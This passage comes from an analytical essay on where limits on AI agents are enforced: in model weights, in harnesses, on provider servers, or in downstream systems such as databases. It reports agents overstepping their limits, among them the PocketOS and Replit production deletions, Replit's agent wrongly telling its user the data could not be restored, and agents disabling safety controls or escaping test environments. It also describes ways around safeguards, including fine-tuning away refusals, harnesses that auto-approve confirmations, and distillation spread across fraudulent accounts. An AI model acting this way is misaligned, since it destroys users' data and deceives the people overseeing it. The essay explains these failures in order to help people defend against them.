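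O'Brien and colleagues had warned that other attacks might do better than theirs. A more decisive test would repeat their 10,000-step attack on rescaled models, using the questions that are harder to guess. Until somebody does that, the 10,000-step figure shows only how the models withstood particular attacks. Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still rank filtering among the most durable defences, but they rely on the earlier studies and don't answer the objection.

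### Why a habit of asking may be easier to remove

These experiments measured refusals of harmful requests and knowledge of biology, not whether an altered model still pauses, or asks before it acts. Any conclusion about limits on agency is therefore an inference, but a discouraging one, because those limits depend on trained habits rather than missing knowledge.

Filtering training data seems to keep knowledge out of a model but not to prevent habits such as complying with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that removing whole areas of science from the data can produce a durable safeguard, but removing toxic text or examples of compliance with harmful requests does not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents. A model that never saw those documents can't easily reconstruct the facts, whereas a tendency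 to comply doesn't depend on any particular fact.

Asking before a payment is a habit in this sense. A model that stops to ask can already fill in the form and press the button, since it must do both once the user agrees. To remove the pause, an attacker only has to train the model to carry on, using examples of payments that went through without a question, which take no rare expertise to produce. An attacker who wants to restore missing biology knowledge, by contrast, has to supply that knowledge.

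A developer also cannot simply filter the training data to stop a model from learning to act. Ordinary text is full of people who finish one step and start the next, and a model that never learned to do so would be useless as an agent. The developer could leave out training on long tasks, so that the model loses track of what it is doing after an hour. This limit might be more durable because the model would lack the ability to continue, but it would also spoil the product for honest customers.

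The owner may not need to alter the weights, because her harness can automatically answer "yes" to the model's confirmation prompts, as some sample programs do with safety checks. This also works on a hosted model.

Refusals in released agents can be weak even before anyone tampers with the model. AISI ran open-weight models through simulated cyberattacks and found that safeguards barely hindered them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers tried again a few times. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, helped British and American government testers with offensive operations without objecting.

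### Can safety be a property of the model?

Researchers who work on tamper resistance don't expect to make safeguards permanent. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. They see some promise in filtering training data, and suggest that other defences might also become stronger if they were run for longer or during pretraining. They say it isn't yet clear whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier.

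The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this effort is misdirected. In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about a deadline that links to a malicious page. A model that refused to write all such messages to avoid helping criminals would also fail honest office workers. Defences such as email filters and browser warnings can examine the link.

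"The Open-Weight Paradox" extends the argument to policy, reasoning that if fine-tuning can also remove the limits from hosted models, restricting downloads closes one route without fixing the underlying weakness. This understates the difference between hosted and downloadable models. A provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data and close the account, and it keeps the altered model on its own servers, but nobody has these controls once the weights are published.

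The two camps disagree less than the titles suggest. O'Brien and colleagues accept that safeguards in the model may not be enough without monitoring and other outside measures, and Thinking Machines likewise treats safety as depending on both the model and the defences around it. They disagree about how much a safeguard in the weights can add, which probably varies with the harm. For harms that require rare knowledge, such as biological weapons, removing that knowledge could slow an attacker down even though the model can't judge his intentions. Phishing depends on context, so there is no special knowledge to remove.

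Most limits on what agents may do fall into the second group. A $5,000 transfer takes the same steps on the screen whether it is this month's rent or a theft. The model has only the information the harness gives it, while the bank can check who owns the account and ask the owner directly.

### What people can already download

Suppose a provider keeps its model's weights private and reliably stops its agent after an hour. A customer who objects to that limit can get around it without breaking the provider's controls, by switching to an open-weight model that is good enough for her task and running it in her own harness for as long as she likes.

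How much capability she gives up depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In AISI's tests of cyberattack skill, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On long simulated attacks, where a model has to plan and act by itself, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap in general ability at four to eight months.

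The substitute may also be cheaper. On tasks that both models could solve reliably, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, while the older closed model it roughly matched cost $12.50.

The gap varies by skill and may widen again. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large advance that two closed models made in April 2026.

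A provider's limit can stop a customer who is willing to switch models only if no downloadable model yet has the restricted ability. Many customers won't switch, because the hosted model is better or more convenient, or because they have no reason to escape the limit.

Developers of open-weight models use the same comparison when they decide what to publish. Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than models already available, so it concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. This reasoning is fair for a single release, but each release raises the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable.

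They also describe a way to slow this down by releasing a model in stages. Z.AI first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, then opened it to more users through its servers, and published the weights only after it finished its safety evaluations. While a new ability exists only on servers, the people who maintain vulnerable systems can use it to find and repair flaws. At the pace AISI measured in cyber skills, they have four to seven months to do this.

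## Limits that the AI provider enforces on its own servers

A customer who uses a hosted model can edit her harness, but each reply still comes from the provider's server. The provider can withhold the reply, use a weaker model to produce it, charge for it or close the account. She can't prevent any of this by changing software on her own machine.

### Which models an account may call

Every request to a provider's API includes a key, a secret string that identifies the sender's account. The server can then check what the account is allowed to do before it runs the model. The address server in MITRE's example lacked this kind of check.

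OpenAI uses such permissions to control who gets help with finding and exploiting flaws in software. Defenders and attackers need many of the same skills, so a ban on the subject would hurt both. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift at the company from restricting what its models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. The resulting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now also goes by the name Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* dates its two tiers, Blue and Red, to August 2026. In its help pages, OpenAI sets out the levels of access:

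| Access | What the account gets | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with the usual safeguards | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals from some general models, for defensive work such as analysing malware | Individuals and organisations |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals from more models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber, for work such as authorised break-in tests | Organisations |
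| Daybreak Red with a further approval | GPT-6 Cyber as well | Organisations that OpenAI approves for this model |

An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that proves she is the one signing in. She can no longer sign in with a password, which makes the account harder to steal. OpenAI may still reject an applicant who meets these requirements.

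The rules for GPT-6 Cyber are stricter. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, compared with "High" for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Customers must list the network addresses they will send requests from. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to a few approved customers.

With Daybreak, two accounts can use the same general model under different safeguards. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't vary the safeguards by user, because everyone who downloads the weights gets the same file.

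The server can identify the account behind a request more reliably than the person who sent it. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the identity check OpenAI introduced for API customers that year verified organisations, not individual users. An approved company could let outsiders send requests through its account. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to do this, but an outsider's request would carry the company's key just as any other request would.

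### Rates and budgets

A provider can limit how much its customers use a model without judging what they use it for. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits on how many requests a whole organisation can send per minute and how much text the model can read and write for it. The allowance refills continuously, so an account limited to 60 requests a minute may get one each second instead of 60 at once.

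Spending limits cap how much the organisation can spend in a calendar month. The cap is $500 in the lowest standard tier, $1,000 in the next and $200,000 in the highest, though larger customers can negotiate their own terms. Once an organisation reaches its cap, the server rejects its requests until the next month unless Anthropic moves it to a higher tier. New customers may start with lower limits while they build up a history, which Anthropic says helps it prevent fraud and abuse.

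A customer can also set herself a lower spending limit. Anthropic's server enforces this one too, but she can raise or remove it at any time. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes a similar monthly cap for each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. Such a cap can stop a runaway agent, or an employee who can't change the account's settings. It doesn't bind the account's administrator, even though the enforcement point is on a server she can't modify.

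### Classifiers and suspensions

Providers also check the content of requests with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that monitor both what customers send and what the model writes. Unlike Stable Diffusion's image checker, these classifiers run on the provider's servers, so customers can't switch them off.

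On Anthropic's newer models, the classifiers screen for cyberattacks, dangerous biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and other breaches of the company's usage policy. A classifier can block a request before the answer begins or cut the answer off partway. Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from the model's own refusals, which come from its training. A classifier may therefore still block a request whose wording gets past the model's trained refusals.

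A customer whose request is blocked can often still get an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how to pass the request to another Claude model, which the server can do automatically. If someone asks Fable, one of the company's most capable models, about building attack tools, the request may go to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier then prevents the customer from using Fable's greater skill for that request, but Opus 4.8 may still discuss the subject.

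In a guide to its safety checks, OpenAI says that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and warns an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can also hold back an answer to a suspicious user while it runs further checks.

Suspending a company for what one of its users did would also cut off everyone else who uses its product. OpenAI therefore lets companies attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user, to each request, and it can block that code alone. Under its rules for cyber models, a company that sends no identifiers may lose access for all its users. But the company's program supplies the identifier, and OpenAI has to ask companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts with them.

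### How far a cap on searches reaches

When a tool runs on the provider's machines, the provider can count each use exactly. How much a usage limit restricts an agent depends on when the count resets.

Suppose a customer wants a report on the world's busiest ports. Her program offers the model Anthropic's web search tool and sets a maximum of 15 searches. If the model calls the tool directly, with one search in each iteration of the server's loop, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* and Anthropic's *Web search tool* imply the following run:

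1. The program sends the question. The server carries out 10 searches, reaches the loop's default limit of 10 iterations per request, and pauses the turn.
2. The program sends the paused turn back unchanged, and the loop gets another 10 iterations.
3. The search count does not restart, because the second request continues the same turn. The model has five searches left.
4. If the model tries a 16th search, the server returns an error in place of the results.
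5. The program asks a follow-up question about the same ports. This begins a new turn, so the model can search another 15 times.

The pause ends a request, and the maximum ends the searching in one turn, but neither ends the run. The customer set the maximum of 15 herself, and could have set a higher one or none. She could also give the model her own search tool, whose searches Anthropic would not count.

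Step 3 has an exception. With newer versions of the tool, the model can write code that runs the searches and filters the results. Searches made this way in earlier requests don't count toward the maximum, so the model in the example would have all 15 again after the pause.

Anthropic's *Server tools* advises developers to limit how many times they continue a paused turn. One Anthropic sample stops after five requests, which allows up to 50 iterations at the default setting. The customer runs that counter in their own program and can change it as easily as the step cap in OpenAI's samples.

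OpenAI similarly lets a customer set the maximum number of calls to its built-in tools in a single response, and the server ignores any further attempts. The customer can ask for another response.

A monthly budget, by contrast, covers all requests, turns and programs together. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, and charges separately for the text that the model reads and writes. An organisation with a $500 cap could therefore run at most 50,000 searches a month. If the text added four cents to each search, the maximum would be 10,000.

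| Limit | Period it covers | Who sets it | How a customer can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's loop limit | One request | Anthropic | Send the paused turn back |
| Anthropic's maximum number of searches | One turn, with the exception above | The customer | Start a new turn or raise the number |
| OpenAI's maximum number of tool calls | One response | The customer | Send another request |
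| A customer's own spending limit at Anthropic | One month | The customer | Raise or remove it |
| The spending cap of an Anthropic tier | One month for the whole organisation | Anthropic | Wait, or ask Anthropic for a higher tier |

Like a step cap in the harness, the short-lived limits help customers control their own costs, but a regulator could not rely on them.

Even the monthly cap limits only what the customer spends on the model, so a reply that costs a few cents can still contain a request for the harness to transfer $5,000.

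### What never reaches the server

The provider's server receives only what the client sends. One of Anthropic's code samples gives the model a client tool for running commands on the customer's computer. When the model sends a command to check the computer's operating system, the sample doesn't run it and instead returns a fixed line of text describing a Linux machine. The text is a placeholder for the developer to replace, but the server accepts it as the command's result, as it would any other text.

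The server also can't track how an answer is used after the client receives it. If a customer asks for a letter about an unpaid bill, the server can't detect whether she sends it to a real debtor or to a thousand strangers who owe her nothing.

A vetted account also doesn't show that a particular action is authorized. A security tester with her employer's consent to attack its network could point the agent at someone else's. OpenAI tells customers who let agents take sensitive security actions to check each proposed tool call against what they are authorized to do, pause risky calls for human approval and keep their own logs. These safeguards all run in the customer's program, where code can give the approval as easily as a person can.

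A customer can also divide a task so that no single request reveals its purpose. Suppose a company wants to train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. It needs answers to thousands of ordinary questions about programming or mathematics. A classifier that checks each question separately won't flag any of them, because only the overall pattern is suspicious. The provider can look for such patterns within an account, but they are harder to find if the company spreads its questions over many accounts.

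In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. A spending cap on each account would not have prevented this, because each new account would have had its own budget.

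Identity checks address this problem by making each new account harder to get. OpenAI, for example, says its business verification may involve a company's registered name, address, registration number and official documents. Low starting limits also help, because they restrict what each false account can do before it has built up a history. In three of its categories, Anthropic also charges for requests that a classifier blocks before any answer begins, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. These measures raise u in the cost model for shared breaks, because the opponent has to spend money or effort again on every account or attempt, but they don't stop an opponent with enough resources.

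Some checks come too late even when the server has the evidence. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misread its instructions, and can stop the conversation. Because the review runs alongside the agent's work, OpenAI warns that an action may be complete by the time the system finds a problem, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it.

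### Programs that presented themselves as Claude Code

A provider may also want to know which program is calling its servers. In 2026, Anthropic's attempts to control which programs could call led to a public dispute with programmers, mostly over money.

Anthropic's API customers pay for each piece of text that Claude reads or writes. Subscribers pay a flat monthly price, up to $200, and can use Claude Code within limits. Makers of other harnesses, such as the free coding agent OpenCode, let people connect their Claude subscriptions to those programs, which identified themselves to Anthropic's server as Claude Code.

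An agent that works through the night uses far more text than a person typing questions. VentureBeat quotes a user who said it was easy to use more than $1,000 worth of Claude Code in a month, at API prices. Users compared the subscription to an all-you-can-eat buffet where Anthropic controlled how fast they ate, and said outside harnesses removed that control.

On 9 January 2026, Anthropic's servers began rejecting subscriptions used through outside harnesses. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the company had tightened its safeguards against programs that imitated the tool. The abuse filters also automatically banned some users by mistake, and Anthropic began reversing those bans. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a blog post by a programmer who uses both Claude Code and OpenCode, criticizes the company for giving no warning and for not spelling out the rule in its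 terms until February. The post also reports that OpenCode removed its support for Claude in March after legal demands from Anthropic.

According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*, the company went further in April and stopped subscriptions from covering outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, which lets people run agents around the clock. Subscribers could still use Claude in these tools if they paid for what they used, through the API or a new "extra usage" system.

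In May, Anthropic partly reversed the change. It announced that from 15 June subscribers would get a monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on their plan, for automated use outside Claude Code. The server would deduct the cost of that use from the credit at ordinary API prices. The blog post's author considers this better than the ban but worse than what subscribers had before January.

Shihipar gave a technical reason for the January block, saying that outside harnesses caused errors that Anthropic couldn't diagnose and that users blamed on the model. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic accepted the same harnesses when their users paid by the amount they used. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was more direct in April, saying that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools."

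In January the server had to determine whether a request came from Claude Code. The client's description of itself is weak evidence, like the network card number that the drawing program checked. A provider can look for other signs of an imitation, but these also come from the client, and a wrong guess can lock out an honest customer. Remote attestation would be stronger evidence, but only if the provider could trust the hardware in every programmer's computer.

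Charging by use means the provider doesn't need to know which program the client is running. The server produces the text, so it can measure the amount without relying on the client. Charging by use also removes the incentive to impersonate Claude Code. Someone who uses $1,000 worth of text a month at API prices on a $200 subscription saves $800 by passing for Claude Code, a saving that disappears if she pays API prices whatever program she uses.

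The May scheme removed only part of this incentive. People who worked interactively in Claude Code kept their flat-rate subscriptions, so an outside program that passed for Claude Code could still save its user money. Anthropic's subscriber usage limits would restrain such a program, because the server counts its usage too.

### Privacy, mistaken refusals and the provider's power

A provider can check only what it reads, so better enforcement usually means less privacy. The classifiers on Fable models examine everything the model receives, including uploaded files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that text the user didn't type can therefore trigger a block. If a doctor gives the model a patient's file, the classifiers examine that too.

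Some organisations arrange zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests and answers. This makes patterns across many requests harder to find. OpenAI applies extra checks to each request from these customers when they use its cyber models. Daybreak membership doesn't include zero data retention, so a vetted customer gives up some privacy by letting OpenAI keep a record of her work, unless she makes a separate arrangement, as well as by proving who she is.

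Mistaken refusals are hard to avoid because dangerous requests are rare. If 100 of every million requests were malicious, a classifier that caught 99% of them and wrongly blocked one in 1,000 of the rest would block 99 malicious requests and about 1,000 innocent ones. These figures are invented, but any fairly accurate test for something uncommon has the same problem.

Anthropic calls its blocks on Fable models "intentionally broad". It tells people who do routine security work to expect frequent fallback to a weaker model, and does not recommend Fable for professional research in biology or drug development. Yet it charges for blocked requests in some categories, including biology, saying that mistaken blocks are uncommon there. Both statements can be true if Anthropic means to block most research that could also help someone make a weapon, and so doesn't count those blocks as mistakes.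 A biologist with a legitimate project would still be charged for a blocked request.

Vetted access can reduce this burden for people who qualify. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets organisations that do legitimate work in the life sciences apply. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a researcher says the restrictions affect half of their work and asks why individuals can't apply. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but a programme that relies on an employer's standing will tend to favour established institutions over people who work alone.

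The provider can also enforce rules that have nothing to do with safety. VentureBeat describes three cases in which Anthropic restricted other AI companies' access. In June 2025 it withdrew most of its capacity from Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than a week's notice. In August it cut off OpenAI, which had been using Claude to compare models and test safety responses. In January 2026 xAI staff could no longer use Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing products, and its classifiers now screen for requests that would help with competing models, as well as requests about weapons and cyberattacks.

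A customer can do little about such a decision. She can't inspect the classifier, and the settings on her own machine don't affect the outcome. OpenAI lets customers appeal to its support staff when a cyber check has wrongly limited their access, but says it can't currently unblock an individual safety identifier.

Competition gives customers some protection. After the January block, OpenCode's creator said he would work with OpenAI to let subscribers to its coding agent use their plans in OpenCode. Some heavy Claude users considered running downloadable models on their own machines. A customer whom a provider has blocked for good reason has the same options.

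## Limits meant to restrain the agent rather than its user

Customers often set a step cap themselves to stop a runaway agent, so they have no reason to remove it from the harness. The agent may have no way to change the harness. Whether a limit is client-side therefore depends on whom it is meant to restrain.

### One harness, several opponents

The travel company in the earlier example runs the harness of its booking agent on its own servers. The same limit in that harness can be weak against one opponent and strong against another:

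| Opponent | Can this opponent alter the harness? | Does a limit in the harness hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The travel company, if a regulator wants to restrain it | Yes, with a text editor | No |
| A traveller who uses the company's website | No | Yes, unless the harness has a flaw |
| A model whose only tools search for flights and book them | No | Yes, unless the harness has a flaw |
| A model that can run any command on the same server | Possibly | Only if the operating system protects the harness from the model's commands |
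| A hotel that hides instructions for the model in its web page | Only through the model | As well as it holds against the model |

The hotel is attempting prompt injection. Its owner has no account on the travel company's server and can act there only by misleading the model, so the owner can't alter the harness if the model can't.

A model can be the opponent in this sense without any hostile aim. Most of the trouble comes from agents that do more than the user asked while trying to finish an ordinary job. They resemble the employee who almost emailed the salaries to the whole company, except that she had no reason to get around the warning. An agent that meets an obstacle often looks for another way to complete its task, and may find the one that nobody blocked.

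### What an instruction in the prompt can do

The simplest way to limit an agent is to tell it what not to do. The harness puts this instruction in the prompt along with the task. The agent then has to enforce the rule on itself, because the instruction doesn't stop the harness from carrying out a forbidden action that the model requests.

A rule written in the prompt fails all three of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. It isn't tamper-proof, because other text in the prompt can outweigh or contradict it. It isn't always invoked, because the harness may drop it when a conversation becomes too long. The mechanism that has to apply it is the whole model, which is too large to verify.

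Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, seems to have lost a rule by the second route. In February 2026 she connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction apparently disappeared when the software condensed the conversation to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting messages, and Yue had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. With read-only access, the agent could still have made suggestions, but the mail service would have refused the deletions.

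Instructions do help, however. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, and recorded whether they did anything outside the job. Three of the four products tested deleted a backup file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The researchers also ran 76 tasks in Claude Code both with and without a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the agent overstepped in 3.9% of runs with the paragraph and 15.8% without it. With GLM-4.6, the rates were 0% and 17.1%.

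Those 76 tasks were unusually sensitive to wording. On a larger and more varied set, stating the scope made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. A good instruction is worth writing, but it is hard to predict how much it will reduce accidents.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how well agents follow stated limits when nothing else restrains them. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority and turned them into 286 tasks, from office work to healthcare. They deliberately left the forbidden action possible in the test environment. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models and three harnesses. Because the tasks came from cases where agents had already overstepped, the rate doesn't estimate how often they do so in daily use.

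Configurations that completed more tasks were no better at keeping within their limits, and giving the models more time to reason lowered the overall violation rate only from 19.3% to 19.1%. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures such as a vague instruction led agents to exceed their limits in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious text. A company that protected its agent only against prompt injection would therefore miss much of the risk.

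### When a separate check is out of the agent's reach

A permission check in the harness, by contrast, doesn't rely on the model's compliance. When the model requests an action, ordinary code compares the request with a list or waits for a person's approval before anything happens. The code applies this check whatever text the model produces.

Qu and colleagues found large differences between harnesses running the same model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a free harness that asks before continuing. The other products ran with permissive settings, so the comparison is more between ways of using the products than between the products themselves. The OpenHands figures also exclude runs that timed out, so they may somewhat understate how often models overstepped.

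Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands and found almost no difference between harnesses, whose average rates ranged from 18.1% to 19.7%. The two results are compatible if what matters is whether the harness stops an action. In the second experiment, none of the three harnesses had an access control that blocked the forbidden actions, so only the model's own restraint could prevent them.

A harness check can fail regardless of the model's judgement if the agent is able to change the check. Many coding agents can edit any file their user can edit, which may include the file listing the commands they are allowed to run. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counted 88 reports of agents bypassing or disabling a safety or security control to get on with a task. The usual protection is to keep the check and its settings under a different account or on a different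 machine, so the agent has no permission to change them.

Second, the check may cover one route but not another. Suppose a harness requires approval whenever the agent uses its tool for deleting databases. If the agent also has a tool for running commands, it can delete the database that way without triggering the approval request. This is a failure of complete mediation, and it is hard to avoid with a general-purpose command tool because commands can do so many things. Isolating the agent on a separate machine leaves fewer routes, but that boundary is also software and can have flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents got out of test environments.

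The remaining place to put the rule is the system the agent acts on. If a bank, code host or database refuses a request, the refusal holds regardless of what the prompt contained or what happened to the harness. It holds even if the customer has rewritten the harness, unless she also controls the other system's settings.

### OWASP's guidance on excessive agency

OWASP's list of the ten most important security risks in software built on language models includes *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which describes a system that can do damage when its model produces an unexpected or manipulated output, whatever the cause. The entry lists three root causes: the agent has tools it doesn't need, its tools have permissions they don't need, or it carries out serious actions without anyone's approval.

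One of its examples is an assistant that summarises a person's email. The developer chose a plugin that can send messages as well as read them. A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the stranger. OWASP suggests three remedies:

- Use a plugin that can only read mail.
- Connect to the mail service through OAuth with read-only permission. OAuth is a standard way for a user to let a program into her account with limited rights and without giving it her password.
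- Require the user to review each draft and press "send" herself.

Removing the sending function is less secure than it looks if the assistant's login can still send mail, because an agent that can run commands might use that login directly. With read-only permission, the mail service rejects the message no matter how the request is made. The user's review is between these two in security, and its strength depends on whether anything other than she can press the button.

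OWASP therefore tells developers to have the downstream system check every request against its own authorization policy instead of leaving the decision to the model. An agent that recommends products, for instance, needs a database account that can read the products table and do nothing else. OWASP also recommends logging and rate limits, but only to reduce the damage, since neither prevents the first harmful action.

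In August, OWASP (2026) published the 2026 edition of the list, which moved excessive agency from sixth place to third. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the editors for the first time combined their usual practitioner vote with records of real incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The vote still made up three-quarters of the score, so the new position mostly reflects expert opinion. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in the announcement (OWASP, 2026) that security has to assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around it.

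### Tidying a test database

Suppose a company keeps two databases on the same server. The production database holds records of real customers, and the test database holds records of invented ones. A programmer asks an agent to delete old records from the test database. She gives it a credential, a secret such as a password or token that proves to the server which account is making a request. The credential belongs to her own account, which can change both databases.

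The agent reads the project's settings to find the database's address. The settings contain two addresses with similar names, and the agent picks the wrong one. It then writes a correct command to delete every customer who has not placed an order for a year, and sends it to the production database.

An instruction never to touch production wouldn't stop an agent that has mistaken real records for test data, because it could delete them while trying to obey. A similar confusion seems to have caused data loss in July 2026. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mixed up a production database and a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

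A confirmation prompt in the harness might show the programmer the command and the address and wait for her approval, which gives her a chance to notice a mistake. But she may have approved forty harmless commands that morning, and the two addresses look alike to her as well. If the agent has put the deletion inside a script, the prompt may show only the script's name.

The third option is to create a database server account that can delete records in the test database but do nothing in production, and to give the agent only that account's credential. When the mistaken command arrives, the server checks the account's rights and returns an error. The agent can then correct the address and finish the job.

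| What goes wrong | Rule in the prompt | Confirmation in the harness | Credential limited to the test database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mistakes production for the test database | The real records are lost | The programmer has to notice | The server refuses |
| A stranger's text tells the agent to empty production | The model may obey the stranger | The programmer has to notice | The server refuses |
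| The agent finds another credential that reaches production | The agent may use it | The harness has to catch the command, and the programmer has to notice | The server accepts the other credential |
| The agent deletes the wrong test records | The agent may not realise | The programmer has to notice | The server allows it |

The third row matters because a narrow credential protects production only if the agent can't reach one with broader access, and programmers leave credentials in many places. *SNARE* (2026) describes a task in which the user asked only for an old database to be moved to a new format. All four coding agents tested exposed production credentials they found along the way.

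### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, found such a credential at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder gives his side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the product for testing, when a credential didn't match.

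The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do so, it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, and Railway deleted the production volume and the backups stored in it without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

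Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules had warned the agent against destructive actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of why it acted, but no one disputes that the agent sent the deletion request.

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that didn't work, and blamed Railway more. He objected that Railway's API required no confirmation, that its tokens had blanket permissions and that its backups disappeared with the original data. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," he wrote. He wanted vendors to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

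Railway accepted part of this. In its reply (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), the company explained that the request carried a valid token, so the API treated it like one from any other program. Railway offered narrower tokens, but it conceded that its website hadn't made the choice clear and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. It also kept separate backups elsewhere, and recovered the database from them or by other means. When Crane wrote, he was still working from a three-month-old copy, but Tom's Hardware later confirmed that he had got his data back.

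The two accounts conflict over whether a better token was available. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but none limited to an operation such as changing web addresses. Crane may therefore still be right that he couldn't have made a token that did only what he needed, but a token limited to staging would have kept the agent away from production.

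Railway also had prior warning, because another customer had lost a volume in the same way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the documentation described such deletions as permanent. Railway advertised a 48-hour recovery period, but it applied only to deletions people made on its website, not to those programs made through the API.

Railway (2026) closed that gap with a repair, announced on 1 May, that also keeps volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours. An agent with a powerful token could still take a customer offline for a morning, but the data would be recoverable whichever token the agent found. With this repair in place, the incident would have interrupted service without losing the data. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers choose tokens.

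### Replit and the code freeze

Replit, which sells an agent for building apps, had a similar failure in July 2025 and fixed it by changing what the agent could access. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent and had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. The agent deleted his production database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that it then wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data, which he recovered himself.

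Lemkin complained that nobody could use a tool in production if it ignored orders. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. In a statement that The Stack reproduces, he said that Replit had begun separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically". Replit also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr had complained that, without one, users risked live code whenever they discussed an idea with the agent.

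Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database by default. For most apps, the agent can still examine production data through a read replica, which is a read-only copy. An agent investigating a customer's complaint can see the real records but not delete them. Unlike the code freeze, which depended on the agent obeying it, this arrangement depends on which database the agent's connection reaches.

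Some other companies have not learned from this. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season.

### Do narrow permissions make agents useless?

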